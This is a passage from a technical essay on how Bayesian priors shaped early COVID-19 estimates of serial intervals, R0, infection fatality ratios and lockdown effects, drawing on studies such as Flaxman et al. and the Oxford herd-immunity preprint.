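As tracers identified more pairs, the estimates fell. Nishiura's team used 28 pairs reported by 12 February and estimated a serial interval of 4.0 days, or 4.6 days for the 18 most certain pairs, according to *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Johns Hopkins' *Serial interval of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* notes that the serial interval was similar to or shorter than the incubation period, which suggested that people were infecting others before developing symptoms.

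*Serial Interval of COVID-19 among Publicly Reported Confirmed Cases* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gave more direct evidence of this. Du and colleagues collected 468 pairs of infector and infected person from mainland China outside Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, and estimated a mean serial interval of 3.96 days. In 59 pairs, the infected person fell ill before the infector, so the serial interval was negative. Li and colleagues had used a Gamma distribution, which gives negative intervals zero probability. Du and colleagues used a normal distribution instead.

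They then combined their serial interval with the growth rate from Wuhan and estimated R0 at 1.32 (1.16 to 1.48). That implies a herd immunity threshold of 24%, compared with 55% for an R0 of 2.2. The R0 estimate was lower partly because they used the serial interval in place of the generation interval. Serial intervals vary more because they also reflect differences in incubation period, and more variation lowers the estimate of R0.

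Ganyani, Kremer and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the generation interval for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, estimated the generation interval itself from symptom dates in clusters of cases. The mean was 5.2 days in Singapore and 3.95 days in Tianjin. They fixed the average incubation period at 5.2 days, but using 4.8 or 6.4 days instead hardly changed the results. The results depended more on the assumption that, when tracers did not know who had infected a patient, the infector had fallen ill first. Dropping this assumption lowered the means to 3.9 and 2.9 days.

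### Isolation had shortened the interval

By late February, new data suggested a generation interval half as long as the one borrowed from SARS. But the data came from places where health workers were quickly isolating patients, which shortens the observed intervals by preventing the infections a patient would have caused later.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Serial interval of SARS-CoV-2 was shortened over time by nonpharmaceutical interventions*, grouped 677 transmission pairs from outside Hubei by when the first person fell ill. The mean serial interval fell from 7.8 days when that person fell ill between 9 and 22 January to 2.2 days when they fell ill between 30 January and 13 February. They estimated that isolating a patient one day earlier shortened the mean by 0.7 days.

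In *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness*, Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate the generation interval as it was before control measures. They used only the 77 pairs in which the first person had fallen ill by 17 January, and corrected for the distortion that rapid growth causes. The mean was 9.7 days (8.3 to 11.2). The SARS figure of 8.4 days was therefore a better guide to uncontrolled spread in Wuhan than the estimates of four or five days that replaced it.

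The mean is sensitive to the cutoff date, ranging from 7 to 10 days for cutoffs from 16 to 19 January. Early contact tracers may also have missed people in the middle of a chain of infection, which would make some intervals look too long. When Sender and colleagues removed the longest tenth of the intervals, the mean fell to 8.3 days, still close to the SARS estimate.

The SARS figure of 9.7 days was itself uncertain. Moser and colleagues estimated mean serial intervals for SARS ranging from 7.4 to 11.3 days, depending on their use of contact tracing data.

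Sender and colleagues estimated R0 at 2.2 (1.9 to 2.7), the same central value Li and colleagues had obtained from six pairs and a prior. Du and colleagues used 78 times as many pairs but estimated a much lower R0, because they combined growth from uncontrolled spread in Wuhan with intervals from places where patients were isolated. They had warned that rapid isolation might have shortened their intervals. The shorter intervals were appropriate for estimating R in those places in February, and using a single interval for the whole period would have distorted the estimates. A prior for the generation interval has to describe the same conditions as the case counts used with it.

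### Seven early estimates of R0

Between 23 and 26 January, seven research groups posted estimates of R0 for Wuhan. Their ranges together spanned 1.4 to 7.1, although most of the groups used similar data. In *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty*, Park, Bolker and colleagues (2020) traced the disagreement to r, G and k, the three quantities in the formula.

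Few groups had reported their growth rate, so Park and colleagues solved the formula for it using each group's R0, G and k. They then pooled the seven values each of the growth rate, G and k with a hierarchical model, and calculated R0 from the three pooled averages. The pooled R0 was 3.0, with a 95% credible interval from 2.1 to 4.6, which was wider than the interval from every group but one.

The groups' intervals were too narrow largely because they treated uncertain quantities as known. All seven fixed k, at values ranging from 0 to 1, and four also fixed G. One group estimated R0 at 3.8 (3.6 to 4.0). On 28 January it revised the estimate to 3.11 (2.39 to 4.13), with the new central value well below the old interval.

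Another group set k to 0, which assumes that everyone infects others after exactly the same number of days, and reported a range for R0 of 2.0 to 3.1. With k = 0, R0 rises exponentially with the growth rate r, so small errors in r become large errors in R0. When Park and colleagues replaced the group's growth rate with the pooled one, including its uncertainty, the range became 2.3 to 8.8.

The next table shows how much each quantity contributes to the uncertainty in the pooled estimate. It applies the formula to the ends of each pooled interval while holding the other two at their central values. The last row uses a hypothetical case from the same paper, in which more data make the interval for the growth rate four times narrower.

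| Quantity that varies | 95% interval | Resulting range for R0 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r, per day | 0.12 to 0.25 | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Mean generation interval G, days | 7.6 to 9.6 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| Squared coefficient of variation k | 0.26 to 1.10 | 3.4 to 2.4 |
| Growth rate r, with more data | 0.16 to 0.19 | 2.8 to 3.3 |

In January, the growth rate was the main source of uncertainty, and all but one of the groups had allowed for it. As case counts accumulate, the growth rate becomes better known and k becomes the largest source, which none had allowed for. Fixing the generation interval therefore leaves out a growing share of the uncertainty.

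The growth rate was also uncertain. One group's estimate of R0 fell from 5.47 to 3.30 when the group assumed that the reporting rate had doubled in mid-January. In *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) used travel data and case reports from across China to estimate that infections in Wuhan had doubled every 2.3 to 3.3 days. Assuming a serial interval of six to nine days, they estimated an R0 of 5.7 (3.8 to 8.9).

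Similar published values of R0 can also hide real differences in growth. Park and colleagues cite a later estimate of 3.8 for 11 European countries, which looks consistent with estimates for Wuhan. With the mean generation interval of 6.5 days used in that estimate, an R0 of 3.8 implies that infections grew at about 0.27 per day, compared with the pooled estimate of 0.17 per day in China.

### A fixed value is a prior with no width

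A forecaster who fixes the generation interval G at 8.4 days gives every other value a prior probability of 0. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so no evidence can change the value. The forecaster may not think of this choice as a prior, since G appears in the model as a constant.

Suppose the case counts show that r is exactly 0.15, and k is 0.3. A forecaster who fixes G at 8.4 days reports an R0 of 2.9 with no uncertainty. Another who fixes G at 5 days reports 2.0, also with no uncertainty. If the first forecaster instead uses a normal prior for G with mean 8.4 and standard deviation 2, the 95% interval for R0 runs from 1.8 to 4.4 and includes both estimates. Data on who infected whom would narrow this interval, but more case counts would not, because they contain no further information about G.

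Pooling studies only partly solves the problem. Two of the seven groups had used 8.4 days, the SARS figure, and another had based its range on SARS and MERS. The pooled interval for G, 7.6 to 9.6 days, therefore mostly reflects how closely the modellers' assumptions agreed, and they agreed partly because some had borrowed from SARS. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such overlap, so adding studies can narrow the interval without adding information. The method also gives more weight to estimates with narrow intervals, so overconfident estimates have more influence on the result.

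### Current advice on delay distributions

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends against using uninformative priors, especially uniform (flat) ones, to estimate serial intervals, incubation periods and similar delays. It allows an informative prior for a delay that is already well known, but advises researchers to report results under a weakly informative prior as well. It also advises users of software packages to check whether the default priors suit their disease.

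Uniform priors on a distribution's parameters can unintentionally favor some values of its mean. Ganyani and colleagues modeled the generation interval with a Gamma distribution, giving its shape a uniform prior from 0 to 30 and its rate a uniform prior from 0 to 20. They called these priors "minimally informative". But the mean is the shape divided by the rate, so the priors imply a 50% chance that the mean generation interval is under a day and a half. They also make a mean near 4 days more than twice as probable as one near 6 days.

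For new data, Charniga and colleagues suggest partial pooling, using a hierarchical model. The model estimates an average delay for each outbreak but pulls it towards the average for all outbreaks. The pull is stronger when the outbreak has few data or when past outbreaks were similar. They think this is probably better than analysing each dataset alone, provided researchers first ask whether the pathogen or its main route of transmission has changed.

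In a rough calculation, pooling SARS and MERS would have given a mean of 6.8 days in January 2020, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 9.4. The prior is normal, with a mean of 11.5 days and a standard deviation of 4.4, calculated from the published means for SARS (8.4 days) and MERS (14.6 days). The calculation combines this prior with the six pairs, assuming that individual intervals have the standard deviation of 3.4 days that Li and colleagues estimated. The pairs get 91% of the weight because the two past diseases differed so much. The 95% interval does not include the uncertainty from having only two past diseases.

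The more cautious prior would have moved the estimate further from the 9.7 days that Sender and colleagues later found, because a wide prior gives the data more influence, including any bias in them. The six pairs may have had short intervals by chance or because of right truncation. This bias arises in a growing outbreak because many people with long intervals have not fallen ill yet, so the data contain too many short ones. Charniga and colleagues, who rank correcting such biases among their most important recommendations, cite an early estimate of COVID-19's incubation period that rose from 3.5 to 4.7 days after correction, enough to lengthen the recommended quarantine from 10 to 14 days.

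## COVID-19 in March 2020: had half of Britain already been infected?

On 24 March 2020, the day after Britain announced its first national lockdown, the Financial Times ran a story headed "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population" (Live Science, *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?*). The story was based on a preprint by Lourenço, Paton and colleagues at Oxford (2020), *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread highlight the immediate need for large-scale serological surveys*. The team had fitted a Bayesian model to the first 15 days of deaths in the UK and in Italy.

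Contact tracers could measure the generation interval that forecasters had disagreed about in January. The Oxford result depended instead on the infection fatality ratio, which nobody had yet measured in Britain. This is the share of all infected people, including those missing from the official case count, who die.

### The model and its priors

The preprint uses a version of the SIR model:

dy/dt = βy(1 − z) − σy

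dz/dt = βy(1 − z)

deaths up to day t = N × ρ × θ × (z on day t − ψ)

Here y is the share of the population that is infectious, z is the share infected so far, and N is the population. β is the transmission rate and σ is the recovery rate. Only a share ρ of the population is at risk of severe disease. A person in that group who catches the virus dies with probability θ, after a delay of ψ days. The infection fatality ratio is therefore ρ × θ.

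| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| R0 | Normal, mean 2.25 or 2.75, standard deviation 0.025 |
| Infectious period | Normal, mean 4.5 days, standard deviation 1 |
| Time from infection to death, ψ | Normal, mean 17 days, standard deviation 2 |
| Date the virus arrived | Flat over all possible dates |
| Probability of death for those at risk, θ | Normal, mean 14%, standard deviation 0.7 percentage points |
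| Share of the population at risk, ρ | Gamma, mean 1% or 0.1% in the main fits |

The two priors on R0 are so narrow that they don't overlap, although published estimates for Wuhan had varied widely two months earlier. But the prior on ρ mattered far more. Lourenço and colleagues cite earlier studies for R0, the infectious period, the delay and θ, but none for ρ. They write only that the people at risk are a fraction of the known risk groups, such as the elderly.

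The next table shows the results. The 5% in the first row is a reading from one of the preprint's charts by the actuary Stuart McDonald, in *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*

| Share at risk, ρ | R0 | Implied infection fatality ratio | Infected in the UK by 19 March | Infected in Italy by 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 1.4% | 5% | – |
| 1% | 2.25 | 0.14% | 36% | 60% |
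| 1% | 2.75 | 0.14% | 40% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 0.014% | 68% | 80% |

Raising R0 from 2.25 to 2.75 added four percentage points to the estimated share of the UK population infected. Changing ρ moved that estimate from 5% to 68%, and the model closely reproduced the recorded deaths in each of the main fits.

### Why deaths could not decide

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible and infections grow at a steady rate r. If the virus arrived on day τ, deaths up to day t are roughly proportional to

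ρ × θ × e^(r(t − ψ − τ)).

Dividing ρ by ten leaves this curve unchanged if the virus arrived ln(10)/r days earlier, which is just under a week if infections double every two days. The preprint's fits follow this pattern. With ρ at 1%, the estimated arrival in the UK was a couple of days after the first confirmed case, and with ρ at 0.1% it was four days before. The flat prior on the arrival date gave the earlier and later starts equal weight. ρ was therefore again non-identifiable from the data, and its value depended on the prior.

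The table below is an invented illustration. A country of 60 million people has recorded 150 deaths. R0 is 2.5, infections initially double every three days, each death comes 18 days after infection, and nobody changes their behaviour.

| Illustration | Fatality ratio 1% | Fatality ratio 0.1% | Fatality ratio 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People infected up to 18 days ago | 15,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
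| Share of population infected by today | 1.6% | 13% | 53% |
| Total deaths nine days ago | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Total deaths today | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total deaths in nine days | 1,200 | 1,170 | 980 |
| Total deaths in 18 days | 9,400 | 7,900 | 3,200 |
| Total deaths by the end of the epidemic | 536,000 | 54,000 | 5,400 |

The death counts up to today are the same in all three columns, although the final tolls differ a hundredfold. After nine more days, the lowest fatality ratio gives about a fifth fewer deaths than the highest, because immunity has begun to slow the epidemic. A forecaster could easily miss this, since a doubling time of 3.3 days instead of 3 would produce the same gap. The difference is obvious after 18 days, but only if nobody intervenes. After a lockdown, deaths may slow either because people are staying at home or because few susceptible people are left.

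Even if the Oxford team had known the fatality ratio, they could not have worked out from deaths how many people had caught the virus by 19 March. McDonald counts 144 UK deaths in the data. If ρ is 1%, these deaths imply about 103,000 infections, or 0.15% of the population, by around 2 March. The model projected the rise from 0.15% to 36% over the next 17 days, which would require infections to double about every two days. Simon Gubbins of the Pirbright Institute pointed out, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, that the model overestimates the speed of spread because it treats the whole country as one well-mixed population.

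### The stated purpose and the headline

The researchers say they never meant the preprint to show that half of Britain had caught the virus. The University of Oxford's *New research stresses the urgent need for serologic testing* (2020) explains that many infections with a small risk group would account for the deaths as well as few infections with a larger one. It describes the need for antibody tests as the key conclusion. Paul Klenerman, one of the researchers, told Galey (2020), in *British study shows unknowns of COVID-19 spread*, that the model "wasn't supposed to predict any particular outcome".

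This fits the preprint's title and much of its text, but the abstract also reports that the UK and Italy had already built up "significant levels of herd immunity", which follows only if ρ is small. All three main scenarios for the UK assumed 1% or less, and values of 3% and 10% appeared only in a sensitivity test. McDonald, writing for a group of actuaries, found it somewhat predictable that reporters would focus on the high figures.

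Critics agreed that antibody surveys were necessary. Several also thought that how many people had already been infected made no difference to policy for the time being, as Sayburn reported in *Covid-19*. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh argued that if infection was widespread, the immediate task would still be to protect hospitals, but a second wave would be much less likely.

That is reasonable for the first few weeks, when deaths would have kept rising in any scenario, but less convincing after that. With an R0 of 2.25, the simple herd immunity threshold is 56%. If 68% of people had already caught the virus, infections would have been falling without a lockdown, and the UK's final toll could not have been more than about 9,400 deaths.

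### What stood behind Imperial's 0.9%

Eight days before the headline, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team (2020) published a report that assumed an infection fatality ratio of 0.9% for Great Britain (95% credible interval 0.4% to 1.4%). A ratio of 0.9% is six times the ratio implied by an at-risk share of 1%, and 64 times the ratio implied by a share of 0.1%.

The figure came from Chinese data, which Verity, Okell and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019*. Their estimate took three main steps:

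1. They allowed for patients who were still ill and might yet die. This gave a case fatality ratio of 3.67%.
2. They assumed that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus, so a shortage of young patients meant that doctors had missed mild cases. Correcting for this lowered the ratio to 1.38%.
3. They used tests of foreign residents flown home from Wuhan around the end of January to estimate how many infections had escaped detection altogether. Six of 689 passengers were infected, and the resulting infection fatality ratio was 0.66% (0.39% to 1.33%).

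The Imperial team then adjusted this for differences in infection rates between age groups and for Britain's population, which gave 0.9%.

The flights provided a count of infections that didn't depend on deaths, which the Oxford model lacked. But only six tests were positive, so the 95% interval for the share infected was wide, from 0.32% to 1.9%. Data from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which health workers had tested everyone, suggested that the estimated fatality rate might be too high. Given the passengers' ages, Verity and colleagues expected 2.8% of those infected to have died by 25 March, but only 1.4% (0.7% to 2.6%) had. They suggested that the passengers might have received better care than average, or that the flight data had missed some mild infections.

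Halving Imperial's figure to match the ship would give 0.45% for Britain, still three times the ratio behind the 36% estimate. Imperial's prior was based on data and was uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. The Oxford priors on ρ, which were not based on data, differed from each other by a factor of ten.

### Evidence already in hand

Several critics argued that existing data ruled out the lowest fatality ratios. Tim Colbourn of University College London and others cited figures from Lombardy, in northern Italy, in a letter to the Financial Times quoted by Ahmed (2020) in *The Coronavirus Crisis*. By 24 March, 1.08 of every 1,000 people in the region had gone into hospital with COVID-19 and 0.42 had died. If only 0.1% of people are at risk and 14% of those die, deaths can't exceed 0.14 per 1,000 even when everyone has caught the virus, which is a third of the rate Lombardy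 had already recorded.

Figures in the paper by Verity and colleagues allow a similar calculation for Wuhan. China had reported 2,946 deaths by 3 March, and about three quarters of its earlier deaths had occurred in Wuhan. If that share held, a fatality ratio of 0.014% would require more than 15 million infections in a city of 11 million people.

On 25 March, Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, told MPs that the government's scientific advisers had considered assumptions like those in the preprint and ruled them out (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2020). The evidence came from Italian villages where health workers had swabbed every resident at different stages of the outbreak. Comparing the results with official case numbers showed how many infections had been missed, and Ferguson said the missed infections were "nowhere near" enough for the Oxford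 scenario.

These arguments rule out an at-risk share of 0.1%, but the death counts are much weaker evidence against 1%. With a fatality ratio of 0.14%, Lombardy's deaths imply that 30% of its people had caught the virus by early March, which is high but not impossible for one of the worst-hit regions of Europe. The village swabs were better evidence on this point, though Ferguson gave the committee no figures from them.

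### What the antibody surveys found

Most people still have antibodies in their blood after they recover, so a survey can estimate how many have had the virus without assuming anything about how often it kills. On 28 May, the Office for National Statistics' *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey pilot* (2020) reported antibodies in 6.78% of the 885 people in England who had given blood samples (95% interval 5.21% to 8.64%), or about 60 people. If 36% of the population had caught the virus, the expected number would have been about 320.

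University of Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter used this result and the death count to estimate the fatality ratio in a comment for the Science Media Centre. If around 6.8% of England's 56 million people had been infected, that was nearly 4 million infections. About 40,000 deaths had been linked to COVID-19, which gives a fatality ratio of around 1%.

With Oxford's ratio of 0.14%, the same 40,000 deaths would imply 29 million infections, or 51% of England. Deaths had grown from 144 across the UK to 40,000 in England, enough to rule out an at-risk share of 0.1%. But a forecaster who believed the share was 1% could still have concluded from deaths alone that half the population had caught the virus. Fewer than 900 blood samples were enough to reject that conclusion, because they measured infections separately from severity.

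A much larger survey, REACT-2, confirmed the result. In *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic*, Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021) analysed home tests taken by 105,651 adults between 20 June and 13 July. After correcting for test errors and differences in participation, they estimated that 6.0% had antibodies. Infections had peaked in early April, so the share infected by 19 March must have been lower. The Oxford model's estimate for that date was therefore probably too high even under its most severe assumption, which gave 5%. This suggests that the model also overestimated the speed of spread.

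In London, the survey found antibodies in 13.0% of adults. Ferguson had told MPs in March that up to 5% of Londoners, or 10% at most, might catch the virus over the next six months. His estimate was too low, but much closer than the Oxford scenarios.

Ward and colleagues note that their antibody survey may have missed some infections, because some people produce few antibodies and levels may start to fall after about 90 days. But for the true share to be 36% rather than 6%, the survey would have had to miss five infections out of six. Fading antibodies are unlikely to explain so large a gap, because the earlier survey in May found almost the same share.

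Ward and colleagues estimated the infection fatality ratio at 0.90% (0.86% to 0.94%). This matches Imperial's assumption partly by luck, because the estimate leaves out care home residents. When they included care home deaths and used excess deaths instead of confirmed ones, the ratio rose to 1.58%, above the top of Imperial's interval, so if Imperial's prior was wrong, it was probably too low.

Surveys could also help to choose between forecasts. *Evaluating the impact of curfews and other measures on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* modelled the epidemic in French Guiana under low, average and high severity, which implied that 31.8%, 17.6% and 10.7% of people, respectively, would have antibodies in mid-July 2020. A survey that month found 15.4%, with an interval from 9.3% to 24.4%. This favoured average severity and ruled out low severity, under which more than half the population would have caught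 the virus by October. It could not rule out high severity, because the interval included 10.7%.

According to the news report *Coronavirus*, Oxford scientists later suggested that colds caused by other coronaviruses might have protected some people who had never had COVID-19, and that Britain might already be safe from a second wave. A survey of antibodies to the new virus could not test directly for this protection, so it could not tell forecasters everything they needed to know about immunity. However, a large second wave reached Britain that winter.

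A measured fatality ratio also goes out of date. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that England's ratio peaked at 0.97% in January 2021 and had dropped to 0.06% by April 2022, after vaccination and earlier infections had given most people some protection. A forecaster still using 0.9% then would have overpredicted deaths 15-fold for a given number of infections.

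## COVID-19 in spring 2020: priors on the effect of lockdowns

In April 2020, as the first wave slowed across Europe, governments had to decide which restrictions to lift. They needed to know whether transmission had fallen, when, and which measure had caused it. Two prominent Bayesian studies addressed all three questions, one using German case counts and the other using deaths in 11 countries. Most governments had introduced their measures only days apart, so the effects were hard to separate. The data showed clearly that transmission had fallen, but the estimates of when and why depended heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

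### The expected answer as a prior

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) fitted an SIR model to German cases up to 21 April, allowing the transmission rate to change up to three times. Germany had cancelled large events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March, and banned most social contact on 23 March. The priors placed one change near each of these dates and were centred on the transmission rate falling by about half each time, from 0.4 per day to 0.2, 1/8 and 1/16.

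Infections fall when the spreading rate is below the recovery rate, whose prior had a median of 1/8 per day. Together, the priors for the two rates give a 19% probability that infections would be falling after events were cancelled, 50% after schools closed and 90% after the contact ban. So before the model used any case counts, its expected result was that the first two measures would slow the epidemic and the contact ban would reverse it.

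Changes in behaviour took about two weeks to show up in the case counts. Dehning and colleagues chose their priors using information available up to 28 March, when the counts held some information about the first change but very little about the contact ban. Any forecast for April therefore needed an assumption about the ban's effect, and a reduction of about half in the spreading rate, with a wide margin, was reasonable. The priors were wide enough to allow a 16% chance that the spreading rate would rise after events were cancelled.

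The table compares the priors with the posteriors. The prior ranges follow from the published distributions.

| Quantity | Prior median | 95% range of prior | Posterior median and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading rate before the measures, per day | 0.4 | 0.15 to 1.07 | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.51) |
| After events were cancelled | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.53 | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) |
| After schools closed | 0.125 | 0.05 to 0.33 | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.20) |
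| After the contact ban | 0.063 | 0.02 to 0.17 | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.13) |
| Recovery rate, per day | 0.125 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.18) |
| Date of first change | 9 March | 3 to 15 March | 7 March (3 to 10) |
| Date of second change | 16 March | 14 to 18 March | 16 March (14 to 18) |
| Date of third change | 23 March | 21 to 25 March | 24 March (21 to 26) |

The data greatly narrowed the range for each spreading rate. Infections grew by 30% a day at first, then by 12% and 2%, and shrank by 3% a day after the contact ban. But the posteriors for the recovery rate and the last two dates were almost the same as the priors. Dehning and colleagues write that the inferred dates match the timing of the government's measures. For the school closures and the contact ban, this match is weak evidence that the measures worked, because the priors allowed each date to move by only about two days.

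### What wider priors changed

A preprint of the same study, *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020), includes the sensitivity checks, in which the team separately widened the priors on the reporting delay, the dates of the changes and the time each change took. The estimated growth rates moved by no more than one percentage point. With date priors about 14 days wide, the model still found three changes, but they came later than in the main analysis. The estimated durations of the second and third changes depended on the prior, because the data did not constrain them.

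The dates probably moved because case counts show when reported cases slowed, which is the date behaviour changed plus the reporting delay. The prior for the delay had a median of 8 days and a 95% range of 5.4 to 11.8 days. When the dates were held close to the announcements, the estimated delay rose to 11.4 days, near the top of that range. When the dates could vary more, the model could keep the delay shorter and move the changes later. Better data on the time from infection to report would have helped to distinguish a longer delay from a later change in behaviour.

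The number of changes also mattered. The team compared models by scoring how well each one predicts a day's count from the other days, where a lower score is better.

| Number of changes allowed | Score and standard error | Final growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 927 ± 9 | +3% |
| 1 | 819 ± 16 | −3% |
| 2 | 796 ± 17 | −3% |
| 3 | 787 ± 17 | −3% |

In every model with at least one change, infections were shrinking by the end. But the scores of the models with two and three changes differed by less than one standard error. In the two-change model, the second change began close to the date of the school closures and lasted longer, so it covered part of the effect attributed to the contact ban in the three-change model. Dehning and colleagues concluded that stopping exponential growth had required all three sets of measures. The case counts are compatible with that conclusion, but they don't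 establish that the contact ban was necessary.

### Working backwards from deaths

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, avoided case counts because testing varied so much between countries and over time. They used deaths up to 4 May in 11 countries with 375 million inhabitants. Their model has three parts:

1. New infections follow the renewal model.
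2. A fixed share of infected people die, after a delay that varies from person to person.
3. Each country starts with its own R, which changes only on days when a measure begins.

The third part has the form

R = R at the start × e^(−(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₆x₆)).

Each x is 1 if a measure is in force and 0 if not, and α is the size of its effect. An α of 0.69, for example, halves R. Five of the six effects are for school closures, bans on public events, isolation of cases, advice on social distancing, and lockdown. The sixth is an extra effect for whichever measure came first. Each effect is the same in every country, except that the last measure a country introduced has an additional effect that can vary between countries.

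Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R had fallen from an average of 3.8 to 0.66. They estimated that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (75% to 87%), but the other measures came too close together for the model to separate their effects. The fall in R itself is well supported. For France, they estimated R at 0.68, and other researchers obtained 0.67 from hospital records. For Germany, they estimated 0.71, and other researchers obtained 0.76 from case reports.

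The study also estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million) by 4 May. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of pandemic modelling, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The 3.1 million figure is the difference in deaths between the fitted model and a scenario in which R stays at its starting value. Adding the 128,928 reported deaths gives about 3.2 million deaths in that scenario, or 0.86% of the population. The study's totals imply that roughly 1% of infected people died, so most of the population would have had to catch the virus by spring. Flaxman and colleagues call the scenario illustrative. They note that it leaves out the changes people would have made to their behaviour without government orders, which biases the estimate upward, and the higher death rate that overwhelmed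 hospitals would have caused, which biases it downward. The estimate does not separate the effects of different measures.

### An asymmetric prior

A normal prior centred on zero would give a 50% probability that closing schools increases transmission. Flaxman and colleagues instead used a Gamma distribution shifted slightly to the left:

α = X − a, where X follows a Gamma distribution and a is a small number.

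X is never negative, so the prior allows a measure to reduce R by any amount but increase it only slightly. Imperial College London's *Priors on Model Parameters*, a guide to software based on the same model, explains that a measure designed to reduce transmission is unlikely to increase it much. The guide adds that the prior can make effects easier to identify when several measures come in quick succession.

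The prior's asymmetry is sensible, but its shape implies that most measures probably do almost nothing and a few do a great deal. The team wanted each measure to be equally likely to have an effect or not, and wanted a flat prior on the combined effect of all the measures. Leaving aside the small shift, six identical Gamma priors make the combined effect flat if each has a shape of 1/6 and a scale of 1. Such a prior gives a 50% probability that a measure reduces R by less than 1%, and a 7% probability that it reduces R by more than half.

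Suppose a country introduces two measures so close together that the death data show only their combined effect, a fall in R from 3.8 to 0.66. The two values of α must then add up to 1.75, but any split of that total fits the data.

| Split of the total | Reduction from one measure | Reduction from the other | R after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 58% | 58% | 0.66 |
| 99 to 1 | 82% | 2% | 0.66 |

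The Gamma prior gives the uneven split about 15 times the density of the even one. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 would favour the even split by about two to one. So a prior can make the effects look identifiable by strongly favouring an answer in which one measure accounts for nearly all of the combined effect. The prior doesn't determine which measure that is, so the choice depends on any small differences in the data and on the model's other assumptions.

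### Sweden and the last measure

Later in 2020, *Nature* published a critique by researchers who had rerun the model's code. They focused on Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. R had fallen below 1 there too, so the model had to attribute the fall to something other than lockdown. It estimated that banning public events had reduced R by 71% (59% to 81%) in Sweden, but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries, where it attributed an 82% reduction to lockdown.

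The critics found that the order of the measures could explain the Swedish result more simply than a difference in how Swedes responded to an events ban. The events ban was the last measure to begin in Sweden, while in most of the other countries the last was lockdown. When the critics made small, plausible changes to which Swedish measure counted as last, most of the effect moved to that measure. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the events ban. It had also moved older students to online teaching while keeping primary schools open, which might or might not count as a school closure.

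The additional effect for the last measure had concealed that the same effects could not explain the deaths in all 11 countries. The model fitted the Swedish deaths poorly without it, but appeared to fit every country well once it was included. The critics agreed that the measures had reduced transmission, but argued that no one could tell from the deaths how much each measure, including lockdown, had contributed.

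This criticism is persuasive. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the other measures. But if the data mainly determine the total effect, a larger effect for one measure leaves less for the rest, so uncertainty about the other measures is also uncertainty about lockdown. Differences in timing between countries provide some information, but the Swedish results suggest too little to support an interval as narrow as 75% to 87%.

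The assumption that measures work immediately also affected the results. Lewis (2020), in a blog post critical of the study, reported that phasing in the effects of two measures over a few days considerably changed the estimates of their relative effects. Lewis also concluded that the study provided no information about the measures' combined contribution. That conclusion goes too far, because the fall in transmission closely followed the measures in so many countries.

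### Assumptions that data cannot update

Dehning et al. and Flaxman et al. both assumed that transmission changed when governments acted. In Dehning et al.'s model of Germany, the date of each change has a prior. The prior for the contact ban makes a change on 27 March very unlikely, but strong enough data could still move the estimate there. In Flaxman et al.'s model of European countries, R can change only on the day a measure begins. Every other day has a prior probability of zero, so no data on deaths could move the date of the change.

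The assumption that R changes only on certain days is part of the model's structure. It has the same effect as a prior with no width, like the fixed generation intervals used in January 2020, but it is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in a table of priors. It has no standard deviation to increase, so researchers have to build a different model to test it.

Suppose people become frightened and cut their contacts in the week before a lockdown, which reduces R from 3 to 0.75, and the lockdown has no further effect. If the model allows R to change only when the lockdown begins, it will estimate that the lockdown reduced R by about 75%. Data on ten times as many deaths would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting it. The model would fit the deaths slightly badly, but this is easy to miss because the time from infection to death varies by weeks. The critics raised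 a similar concern about the European model, whose intervals narrowed as data accumulated and could give a false sense of reliability.

Some structural assumptions are necessary. *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model needs a fixed or very tightly constrained fatality ratio. Without one, it may be impossible to distinguish herd immunity from the effect of the measures, as in the Oxford scenarios. Outside evidence can justify a fatality ratio, and Flaxman and colleagues could cite an antibody survey in Spain that closely matched their estimate of infections. They had less evidence for the assumption that people changed their behaviour only on the days when governments acted.

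### Relaxing the assumptions

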